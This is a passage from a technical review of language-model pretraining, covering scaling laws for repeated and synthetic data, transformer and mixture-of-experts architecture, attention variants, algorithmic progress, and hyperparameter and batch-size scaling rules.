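D is now the number of fresh tokens, each used once. D' is the number of derived tokens, which can be repeats or paraphrases of the fresh text. The factor η (eta) is the value of a derived token compared with a fresh one, from 0 for worthless to 1 for equally good. With r = D'/D, they set

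η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

The first repeats are worth almost as much as new text, and each later one is worth less. However large r becomes, the derived tokens add at most R* times the value of the original corpus. R* is the saturation ceiling, and the corpus can never be worth more than D × (1 + R*) fresh tokens. The ceiling itself follows

R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

For repetition, the fit gave ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. Both exponents are negative, so repetition helps less when the model is larger or has more fresh text per parameter.

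The team fitted the law to models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, trained on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens from Dolma 3 and up to 120 billion derived tokens. A law with a constant ceiling had about 40 per cent more error than this one on repeated-text runs left out of the fit. Benchmark scores followed the loss closely whether the extra tokens were repeats or paraphrases.

For a model of 8 billion parameters with 160 billion fresh tokens, the published constants give R* = 1.38:

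| Passes over the text | Equivalent fresh tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 billion | 1.895 |
| 2 | 274 billion | 1.849 |
| 4 | 356 billion | 1.830 |
| 8 | 380 billion | 1.825 |
| Unlimited | 381 billion | 1.825 |

Four passes take as much compute as one pass over 640 billion fresh tokens, which would give a loss of 1.794. Repetition therefore gives about two thirds of the improvement that new text would. These losses are lower than the earlier ones for the same model because Qin and colleagues used different text.

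The law divides training into three regimes. In this example, training is compute-bound while the loss is between 1.895 and 1.825, because further passes still lower the loss. At 1.825 training becomes data-bound, and only fresh text helps. With unlimited fresh text, the loss would fall to 1.673, which is E + A/N^a. Training would then be model-bound, and only a larger network could reduce the loss. The compute-bound range is much wider for small models. With the same constants, it runs from 5.44 to 3.70 for a model with 30 million parameters and 600 million fresh tokens.

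The 8-billion-parameter figures are an extrapolation, since the largest model in the study was 13 times smaller. When the team fitted the law using only models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the loss of larger ones, the typical error was about 8 per cent, while the whole benefit of repetition in the table is under 4 per cent. Qin and colleagues recommend four passes only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter, and fewer for larger ones. That threshold is also rough, because by their own constants the 8-billion-parameter model would still be gaining a little at four passes.

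The law also leaves out overfitting, in which a network memorises repeated text and its loss on new text rises. In this formula, derived tokens may fail to lower the loss, but they can't raise it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* adds an overfitting penalty that depends on model size.

### Training recipes for repeated text

How soon overfitting begins depends on the training settings. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how far the loss can fall when the text is fixed and compute is unlimited, in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. With ordinary settings, adding parameters or passes over the text eventually made the models overfit. The team improved the results by increasing weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, and the best setting was 30 times the usual one.

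They lowered the loss further with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are combined. Running several models for every answer takes a lot of compute, so they used distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the ensemble. A student one eighth the size kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's benefit. On a collection of mathematical text, the methods used data 17.5 times as efficiently as ordinary continued pretraining.

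Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that batch size matters as well. Min trained models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly on a pool of 1 billion tokens. For the largest model, the results were:

| Recipe | Best loss | Passes at best loss |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 512 sequences | 3.124 | 8 |
| Batches of 64 sequences | 2.977 | 20 |
| Batches of 64, with the changes below | 2.946 | 32 |

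Gradients from small batches are noisier, which probably makes it harder for the network to memorise the text. But batches of 16 did worse than batches of 64 because the many extra updates led to overfitting again. The last row adds three changes. The program joins documents into new sequences on every pass, the network uses the same weights to read tokens and to score them, and weight decay applies to those shared weights. With batches of 64 and the original recipe, the best weight decay for one pass was also the best for 20, so Kim and colleagues' factor of 30 isn't a general rule.

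The two approaches to repetition agree at the scale of Min's experiments but not at much larger scales. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters and 1 billion tokens, Qin and colleagues' constants imply that 27 passes bring 90 per cent of the possible benefit, close to what Min observed. For a model of 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, they imply that fewer than two passes are enough, while Min's extrapolation gives 214. Both studies find that larger models benefit from fewer passes. They disagree about the effect of more text, which lowers the ceiling in Qin and colleagues' law but allowed more useful passes in Min's experiments. The best number of passes for a leading model is therefore unknown.

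Min presents the case of 70 billion parameters only as an illustration, but it shows that such a run could take too long to be practical. The 214 passes would take about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is feasible and close to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. But the run would need 340 million sequential updates, which Min estimates would take 22.6 years on 6,144 Nvidia H100 chips. More chips can process larger batches, but larger batches overfit sooner. In Min's experiments, large batches were best when time was short. With more time, a small batch on 16 chips reached a lower loss than a larger one on 64.

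### Rephrased and synthetic text

A developer can also use a language model to write new training text, and models can generate enough of it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was already generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. At that rate, it would generate around 36 trillion tokens in a year, as much as all the training text for Qwen 3. Studies have reached very different conclusions about how much models learn from model-written text.

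Qin and colleagues had a model of 1.7 billion parameters, SmolLM2, rewrite documents from Dolma 3 as questions and answers, lists of frequently asked questions, tables, and mathematics problems or encyclopedia entries. It made up to 16 versions of each document. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their constants give these saturation ceilings:

| Parameters | R* for repetition | R* for paraphrases |
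|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 13.6 | 35 |
| 100 million | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 billion (extrapolated) | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| 8 billion (extrapolated) | 1.4 | 0.02 |

Paraphrasing training text was clearly better than repeating it for models below about 50 million parameters, while repetition was clearly better above about 190 million. When there was less fresh text per parameter, paraphrasing stayed competitive up to 600 million. Extrapolating to larger models, the team concludes that paraphrasing is ineffective at 7 billion parameters or more.

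The comparison leaves out the compute needed to write the paraphrases. At two operations per parameter, SmolLM2 needs about 3.4 billion operations to write a token, not counting those for reading the original document. Training a 30-million-parameter model on that token takes 180 million, about one nineteenth as many. For a 600-million-parameter model, the two amounts are roughly equal. The compute used for writing therefore matters most for the small models that benefit most from paraphrases, unless the developer can reuse the text in many training runs.

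Other controlled studies are much more favourable to synthetic data. Maini and colleagues found in 2024 that rephrasing web documents made pretraining about three times faster, according to Qin and colleagues. Kang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a mixture with about 30 per cent rephrased text sped up training 5 to 10 times.

Ettinger and colleagues also had good results with mathematics. They tested each candidate text in a short extra stage of training, on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion of ordinary web text, and compared this with training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Mathematical web pages rewritten by Qwen 3 raised the score by 18.5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 27.4 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rewriting, because the comparison text was general web pages rather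 than the original mathematical ones.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A speedup is how much sooner a model reaches a given result, while R* is how much value a fixed corpus can provide. Rephrased text could speed up early training and still have a low R*. The tests also differ, since Qin and colleagues measured loss on ordinary documents, while the Olmo team looked for better answers to mathematics problems.

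The model that writes the text probably matters too. The essay *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* points out that training on synthetic text also distils the model that wrote it. Qwen 3 had trained on six times as much text as Olmo 3, so the pages it rewrote could contain knowledge that the originals lacked. SmolLM2 was much larger than most of the models that Qin and colleagues trained on its paraphrases, but a 7-billion-parameter model would be about four times larger than SmolLM2. The predicted failure of paraphrasing at that size may therefore be partly due to using such a small model to write the paraphrases. The study doesn't show how well paraphrases from a stronger model would work.

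Synthetic text also varies in how closely it depends on a reliable source. The essay describes asking Claude for short stories about historical events, three out of four of which were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. Giving the model a different source document each time produces more varied text and fewer invented facts. For code, a program can run tests and discard wrong answers. Similar checks are possible for mathematics but not for most other writing.

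Translated training data can harm a model even though it closely follows a source text. *Agaram 2.5B* reports that instruction data translated into Tamil had made the team's previous model worse. For the new model, the team used only about 1.5 billion of its 8.8 billion tokens of translated Tamil. It also limited machine-translated text in romanised Tamil to 0.8 billion of 6.9 billion tokens, but most of the mixed Tamil and English in the training data was still machine-generated.

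## Architecture: what the design of the network changes

Networks of different designs reach different losses when trained on the same text with the same compute. Most large language models are variants of the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Designers have since changed almost every part of it, but they have kept its basic layer.

### One transformer layer

A transformer's width is the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token. The running example, a model with 8 billion parameters, has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers. In each layer, an attention block draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then works on each position separately.

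The attention block multiplies each position's list by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. Queries and keys determine how much each earlier position contributes, and values determine what it contributes. For position i, the layer computes a score for every position j up to and including i:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and d is the length of the lists. Longer lists tend to give larger sums, so the layer divides by √d. Without this step, softmax would often give nearly all the weight to one position, and the gradients would be tiny. Softmax turns the scores into weights a_ij that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

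o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Suppose d is 4 and a query's products with three keys are 4, 2 and 0. The scores are then 2, 1 and 0, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Later positions get no score, because the model has to predict them.

The example model does this 32 times in parallel in every layer. Each "head" has its own query weights and works with lists of 128 numbers, so one head can link a pronoun to its noun while another links a verb to its subject. An output matrix then combines the results into one list of 4,096 numbers. The formula for the scores does not account for word order, so many models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. This makes the score also depend on the distance between the two tokens.

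The feed-forward block expands the list to 14,336 numbers, applies a non-linear function and shrinks it back to 4,096. A common version, SwiGLU, expands the list with two matrices, applies a smooth non-linear function to one result, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and uses a third matrix to shrink the product. Without a non-linear step, the block's matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

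Each block adds its output to the list instead of replacing it:

x ← x + attention(norm(x))

x ← x + feedforward(norm(x))

This running sum is called the residual stream. It gives gradients a direct path back to the early layers, because addition passes them on unchanged. Normalisation ("norm") divides the list by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned scale, which keeps the inputs to each block at a similar size.

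One layer of the example has these parameters:

| Part | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Keys | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 million |
| Values | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 million |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Feed-forward | 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 176.2 million |
| Normalisation | 2 × 4,096 | 0.008 million |
| Total | | 218.1 million |

The key and value matrices are smaller because the 32 heads share eight sets of keys and values. Together, the 32 layers have 6.98 billion parameters. With a vocabulary of 125,000 tokens, the embeddings and the final layer add 1.02 billion, for a total of 8.0 billion.

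### Mixture-of-experts

Feed-forward blocks hold four fifths of a layer's weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many of these blocks, called experts, but each token passes through only a few. A small matrix called the router scores every expert for each token. The layer runs the highest-scoring experts and adds their outputs, weighted by their scores, to the residual stream.

Total parameters include every expert. Active parameters are the ones the model uses to process a single token, and they determine the compute per token. If each layer of the running example had eight feed-forward blocks and used one per token, the model would have about 47 billion total parameters but still 8 billion active. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active.

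Training has to spread tokens evenly across the experts, since an expert that receives few tokens learns little. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes one method, which adds a correction to each expert's score during selection and adjusts the corrections after every training step according to how many tokens each expert received.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters to measure how much compute this design saves. They held the compute per token fixed and varied the number of experts. Loss kept falling as the share of active experts shrank, down to 0.8 per cent, the lowest share they tested. Splitting the experts into smaller ones also lowered the loss, but splitting them too finely raised it again.

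The saving over a conventional "dense" model, which uses all its weights on every token, grew with training compute. For a design with 3.1 per cent of its experts active and experts of near the best size, their fitted law comes to roughly

gain = 7.2 × (C/10²²)^0.10

The gain is 4.6 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7.2 times at 10²².

The fit relied on runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the team tested it with a larger pair of models. One was a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active. The other was a dense model with 28 layers of the size counted above, or 6.1 billion parameters. Both trained on 1 trillion tokens, so the mixture-of-experts model used about a seventh of the compute. Their final losses differed by about 0.01, and the mixture-of-experts model had a slightly higher average benchmark score, 45.5 against 44.0. Despite the nearly equal loss, it scored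 only 35.7 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the dense model scored 48.0.

Mixture-of-experts models save compute, but they also need more text than dense models, so they use up the limited supply of good text faster. Under the rules Tian and colleagues fitted, a budget of 10²² FLOP calls for about 320 billion tokens for a model with 7.8 per cent of its experts active, and 180 billion for a dense one.

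A sparse model also takes longer to run on real hardware than its operation count implies. The experts usually sit on different chips, so the chips must exchange data, and each expert processes small batches that use a chip inefficiently. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a scaling law to models with up to 79 billion total parameters. For a fixed number of operations, the predicted loss was lowest at the greatest sparsity they covered, with 98.5 per cent of parameters inactive. But on 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.70 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse. When they instead fixed the hardware and time at 32 chips for five days, a less sparse model had the lowest predicted loss, 0.031 below that of the sparsest.

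A developer short of memory should use more of the experts it has. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) finds that total parameters have the largest effect on loss, but that for a given total, activating more experts helps. This is compatible with the results of Tian and colleagues, who held the compute per token fixed and let the total grow, so a developer short of compute should still add experts.

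### Changes to attention

In ordinary attention, each new token needs a score for every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of attention. The model also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory while it writes. Designers have reduced these costs in several ways:

| Variant | What changes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query | Several heads share one set of keys and values | Some variety among the heads |
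| Latent | The model stores a short compressed list for each token and rebuilds keys and values from it | Some detail, plus extra computation |
| Sliding-window | Each token draws only on the most recent few thousand | Direct access to distant text |
| Sparse | A small scoring network selects which earlier entries to use | Anything it wrongly leaves out |
| Linear | A summary of fixed size replaces the stored keys and values | Exact recall of long texts |

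The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* traces grouped-query and latent attention back to a 2019 design in which all heads shared a single set of keys and values. That design made long texts practical but lowered quality, and the two later methods recovered most of the loss.

*DeepSeek-V4* combines compression with selection. In some layers, the model merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into one entry, scores the merged entries with a small network and uses only the highest-scoring ones, along with the most recent tokens in uncompressed form. Other layers compress the text much more heavily and use every entry. At a length of 1 million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27 per cent as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, many layers also reuse the entries selected by an earlier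 layer. Lengthening its context from 4,000 to 1 million tokens raises the number of operations needed to write each token by only a quarter. These models also differ from their predecessors in size and training data, so comparing benchmark scores doesn't isolate the new attention's effect on quality.

Linear attention makes the work per token constant. The version in *Olmo Hybrid*, Gated DeltaNet, keeps a matrix S for each head and updates it at every token:

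S ← αS(I − 2βkkᵀ) + vkᵀ

The output is S multiplied by the query. I is the identity matrix, which leaves S unchanged, and kkᵀ picks out the value S holds under the key k. The factor α, between 0 and 1, makes old content fade. The factor β, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value under that key the update removes, and at 0.5 it removes all of it. The last term stores the new value. For a text of 32,000 tokens, this state takes about 1 mebibyte per layer, compared with 128 mebibytes for grouped-query attention and 512 for full attention. But the matrix has limited capacity, so networks made entirely of such layers have trouble copying or looking up exact passages.

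Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent layers. The Olmo team built one from its 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, by replacing the sliding-window attention layers, which made up three quarters of the total, with Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent. The two models had nearly the same parameter count and training speed, and both trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer training tokens, and its MMLU score with 49 per cent fewer.

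| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, after pretraining | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Code, after pretraining | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Mathematics, after further training | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code, after further training | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Finding information in 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| Finding information in 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |

The models in the last two rows use the same method of adapting to long texts. With a different method, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens. It was slightly worse at finding information in short texts but much better in long ones, so keeping full attention in a quarter of the layers seems to make up for the poor recall of the other layers. The comparison is close but not exact, because the team also changed some training settings, including the batch size in the later stage.

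### What the older changes were worth

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested how much compute earlier innovations had saved. They took a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
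| Normalise before each block, not after it | 1.87 |
| Use the AdamW optimiser, not plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Encode positions by rotation, not by adding waves of fixed frequencies | 1.44 |
| Use SwiGLU, not the simpler GeLU | 1.17 |
| Use root-mean-square normalisation, not the older layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Use a newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the main type of language model before 2017, which reads tokens in order and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from the LSTM to an early transformer, gave a predicted total gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. For four changes made since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 times, but the gain measured by reversing them together was only 1.33 times.

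The team attributes this to components working best with others of their own era. An old component can do more harm in a modern network than in the one it was designed for, which makes its replacement look too valuable. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, though. Lines fitted to many model sizes gave the measured totals of 7.9 and 1.33, while individual training runs gave 5.9 and 2.7. Either way, gains from separate experiments can't simply be multiplied together.

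The gap between the LSTM and the transformer widened with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted these curves:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. Setting the two models' loss curves equal shows that the ratio grows as the LSTM's compute to the power of 0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in that compute.

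The team extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, it estimated a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM:

- Moving from the LSTM to a transformer that follows the 2020 advice on model size gives 352 times.
- Moving to the Chinchilla balance of parameters and text gives another 3.7 times.
- All the other changes, including mixture-of-experts, give 2.6 times.

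An earlier estimate from published models by Ho and colleagues was 22,000 times.

The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The largest experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates to more than 10,000 times as much compute. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25 per cent larger or smaller, with the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. All the models had fewer than 30 million parameters and read only 128 tokens at a time, too few to test designs for long texts. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, and better settings might improve the LSTM's curve. The experiments are good evidence that the gap widened over the range they covered, but only weak evidence of its size in a large model.

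### Constant gains and steeper slopes

Some design changes multiply efficiency by a constant. If a change halves the compute needed at both 10¹⁸ and 10²⁴ FLOP, a small experiment is enough to measure it. Other changes make loss fall faster as compute grows. Their advantage increases with scale, so a small experiment underestimates them and may even favour the older design. The four transformer changes since 2017 look like the first kind, because the fitted exponents were close, at 0.093 with them and 0.089 without. The move from the LSTM to the transformer looks like the second kind.

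Researchers disagree about whether the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant gain of 2 times, based on earlier studies. The theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants of the scaling law and not the exponents. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the gain grows with scale and is probably larger than 2, citing Tian and colleagues and a study that estimated a gain of about 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. The test with 1 trillion tokens is strong evidence of a gain well above 2. It is weaker evidence that the gain grows with scale, because the formula of Tian and colleagues implies growth of only about 26 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute, which is hard to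 separate from the effects of tuning.

The hybrid design is a similar case. When the Olmo team fitted scaling laws to smaller models, the exponents for the hybrid and the transformer were statistically indistinguishable. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the coefficient of the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. That difference alone means the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to bring the data term down to the same value, at any model size. *Olmo Hybrid* projects that the token saving will grow from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. This growth depends on fitted values with wide, overlapping confidence intervals, so a constant saving explains the results about as well.

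### Designs that make large runs possible

Some designs save little compute in a small test but are needed to train or run a large model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared openly published model recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest recipe was only 3.7 times as efficient as the one for GPT-2. They argue that model research mattered mainly because it made it possible to use more compute. As networks grow, gradients can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become too slow.

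The residual stream in DeepSeek-V4 is designed to prevent such failures. An earlier method, hyper-connections, replaced the single stream with several parallel ones and used a learned matrix to mix them at each layer. This improved results, but training often became unstable in networks with many layers. If each layer amplified the signal by 10 per cent, 60 layers would amplify it about 300 times. *DeepSeek-V4* therefore restricts the mixing matrix to non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Such a matrix can redistribute the signal among the streams but can't amplify it, however many layers the network has.

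Other designs save time or money without changing a model's loss for a given number of operations. FlashAttention computes ordinary attention in a different order, so that the chip moves less data to and from memory. It gives the same result in less time, but a comparison based on operations would show no gain. Patel and Han note that their test also doesn't capture the benefit of grouped-query attention, which is that the model costs less to run.

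## Hyperparameters: learning rate, batch size and how settings carry over to large models

A developer can train a small model hundreds of times to find good settings, but can usually afford only one full-size run. The best settings for the small model are often wrong for the large one, so the developer has to predict which settings will work at full size. Some teams scale the network's parts so that the best learning rate stays the same at every size. Others do many small runs and use the results to fit formulas that predict the best settings.

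### What each setting does

For years the default optimiser was AdamW, a version of Adam. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, write its update to a weight w as

w ← w − η × m/(√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here m and v are Adam's running averages of the gradients and of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes most steps about the same size, whatever the scale of the gradients. The learning rate η sets that size. If η is too low, the weights are still far from good values when the compute runs out. If η is too high, the updates overshoot, and beyond some point the loss jumps and never recovers.

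Schedules begin with a warmup because the first values of m and v come from only a few batches and can produce bad steps. Later the learning rate falls so that the weights can settle. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared schedules that end at a tenth of the peak rate with schedules that end at a fixed rate of 0.00001. Ending at a tenth of the peak made lower peaks look best, because a high peak left the final rate too high.

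A batch size can be too small, which makes the gradients noisy, or too large, which leaves too few updates.

The last term in the rule is weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ at every update. The effect of an update therefore fades to about 37 per cent after 1/(ηλ) further updates. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, this fading time is 33,000 updates, most of the 40,000 in the running example of 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens. If decay is too weak, the weights keep the effects of early updates made when the model was still poor. If it is too strong, they reflect only the most recent text. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Power Lines* that the best fading time is about a fifth of the run at 20 tokens per parameter, and a smaller share when there are more tokens per parameter. In the example, that would mean raising λ to about 0.4.

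The random starting weights also need the right spread. If they are too large, the signal grows as it passes through the layers, and if they are too small, it fades.

### Scaling rules that keep the best learning rate fixed

A wider network usually needs a lower learning rate. In a test with small image classifiers, *Tensor Programs V* (2022) found that the best rate fell roughly tenfold as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. The widest network trained very badly or diverged at the narrowest network's best rate.

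With Adam, a wider network needs a smaller learning rate because each update changes its hidden layers' outputs more. Each output of a hidden layer is a sum of n products, where n is the width. With random starting weights, the products partly cancel, so the sum's typical size grows only as √n. But an update moves the weights in directions that match the layer's inputs, so its n contributions add up and the resulting change grows as n. Adam moves each weight by about η, the learning rate, so one step changes the output by an amount proportional to η × n. If the network is 16 times as wide, the output changes 16 times as much per step unless the developer divides the learning rate by 16.

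The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, applies this reasoning to every part of the network. Widening a model from 256 to 4,096 calls for these changes:

| Part | Spread of starting weights | Learning rate with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden matrices | Divide by 4 | Divide by 16 |
| Final layer | Divide by 16 | Divide by 16 |

μP also divides attention scores by d instead of √d, because training aligns queries with keys and their products then grow as d. With these rules, a developer can tune a narrow model and copy the base settings to a wide one. The *Tensor Programs V* team tuned a model of 40 million parameters, transferred the settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and beat OpenAI's published results for that size. The tuning took only 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining the large model.

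Depth causes a similar problem, since every layer adds its output to the residual stream. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, scale each block's output by the number of layers L:

x ← x + (1/L) × block(x)

Earlier researchers had favoured 1/√L. With that factor, the learning rate must also fall as 1/√L, so in a very deep network each layer's weights barely move and the layer learns little that is new. With 1/L, the learning rate can stay the same. The resulting method, CompleteP, kept the best learning rate stable from 2 to 128 layers. At 1.9 billion parameters, it used 12 per cent less compute than μP when each method used its best model shape, and 34 per cent less with 179 layers.

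The choice of factor isn't settled. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that both factors let the learning rate transfer, and that 1/√L gave a slightly lower loss in their largest model. They also added rules for batch size and run length. Under their rules, the learning rate and weight decay both double when the batch size quadruples, and both halve when the amount of text quadruples at the same batch size. Settings tuned with 50 million parameters and 1.6 billion tokens still worked with about 600 times as much compute.

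Under both the Apple rule and *Power Lines*, old updates should fade over the same amount of text when only the batch size changes. *Power Lines* achieves this by raising weight decay in proportion to batch size and leaving the learning rate alone. Tuning weight decay beat tuning the learning rate at six of the eight batch sizes it tested. When a model is trained on more tokens per parameter, the Apple rule keeps the fading time at the same share of the run, while *Power Lines* reduces that share.

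### Formulas fitted to many small runs

Li and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese company StepFun, took the empirical route. They trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total, using nearly a million hours of Nvidia H800 time. Their Step Law is

η = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

M = 0.58 × D^0.571

where M is the batch size in tokens and N leaves out the embeddings. The best learning rate falls as the model grows, while the best batch size depends only on the amount of text. As *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) explains, this complements μP, which covers changes in width for a fixed amount of text.

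The team tested the law on a model of 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, training 120 copies with different settings. Step Law's settings gave a loss 0.09 per cent above the best loss. Formulas from Kaplan and colleagues and from DeepSeek gave losses about 0.9 per cent above it, and one from Porian and colleagues gave a loss 0.4 per cent above it. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, a loss 0.9 per cent higher in this run is equivalent to discarding a quarter of the training text. The test favoured Step Law because the runs used StepFun's data and schedule, whereas the other teams had fitted their formulas under different conditions, often with a higher final learning rate.

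For the running example, Step Law gives a learning rate of 0.00047 and batches of 1.4 million tokens, while DeepSeek's formula gives 0.00059 and 4.2 million. Researchers also disagree about whether more text calls for a higher or a lower learning rate. In Step Law the rate rises as D^0.307, and in a Microsoft formula it falls as D^(−0.32). Much of this disagreement comes from batch size, because StepFun let the batch grow with the text, and larger batches allow higher rates. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) likewise finds that the best rate can rise with the amount of text if the batch grows in a suitable way.

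Later work casts doubt on a universal formula. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a law fitted to models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters, which predicts a learning rate of 0.00051 at a batch size of 33 million tokens. A formula from another model family, Laguna, gives about 0.00032 after a rough correction for its different schedule. The AliceAI law also depended strongly on the text used to measure the loss.

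### Critical batch size

Large batches let a developer use more chips at once and finish sooner, but they require more text. The usual model of this trade-off describes how much text D and how many updates K a run needs to reach a given loss:

D = D_min × (1 + M/M_crit)

K = K_min × (1 + M_crit/M)

D_min is the amount of text a run needs with very small batches, and K_min is the number of updates it needs with very large ones. At the critical batch size, M_crit, the run needs twice D_min and twice K_min. Quadrupling the batch size from there cuts the updates to 1.25 times K_min but raises the text to 5 times D_min.

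Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the amount of training text and doesn't depend on model size. Kaplan and colleagues had described it as a function of the loss. The newer result means that a small model trained for a long time can use many chips efficiently. Developers can also enlarge the batch during a run. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reports an increase from 8 million to 32 million tokens after the first 200 billion tokens of training. For the running example, a fit by Hanlin Zhang and others, cited by Bergsma and colleagues, implies that training with batches of 4 million tokens takes about 20 per cent more text than training with very small ones.

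In these equations, smaller batches always save text. In practice, batches can also be too small. Bergsma and colleagues trained a model of 610 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, retuning weight decay for each batch size. The last column converts their losses into wasted text using the refitted Chinchilla constants:

| Batch size (sequences) | Loss | Text wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 2.579 | 10% |
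| 252 | 2.563 | 0% |
| 504 | 2.570 | 4% |
| 1,008 | 2.592 | 16% |
| 4,032 | 2.733 | 60% |

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposed a loss formula in July 2026 that allows for a best batch size above the minimum. It splits the data term of the Chinchilla formula into one term for batch size and one for the number of updates:

L = E + A/N^a + P/M^p + Q/K^q

A larger batch lowers the third term, but for a fixed amount of text it also means fewer updates, which raises the fourth. Substituting K = D/M and setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

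p × P/M^p = q × Q/K^q

so the best M grows as D^(q/(p+q)) and doesn't depend on N. Fitted to StepFun's runs, this gives M = 0.667 × D^0.566, almost the same as Step Law. On a second set of runs, from the project that Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, describe, the best batch size grew slightly faster with the amount of text.

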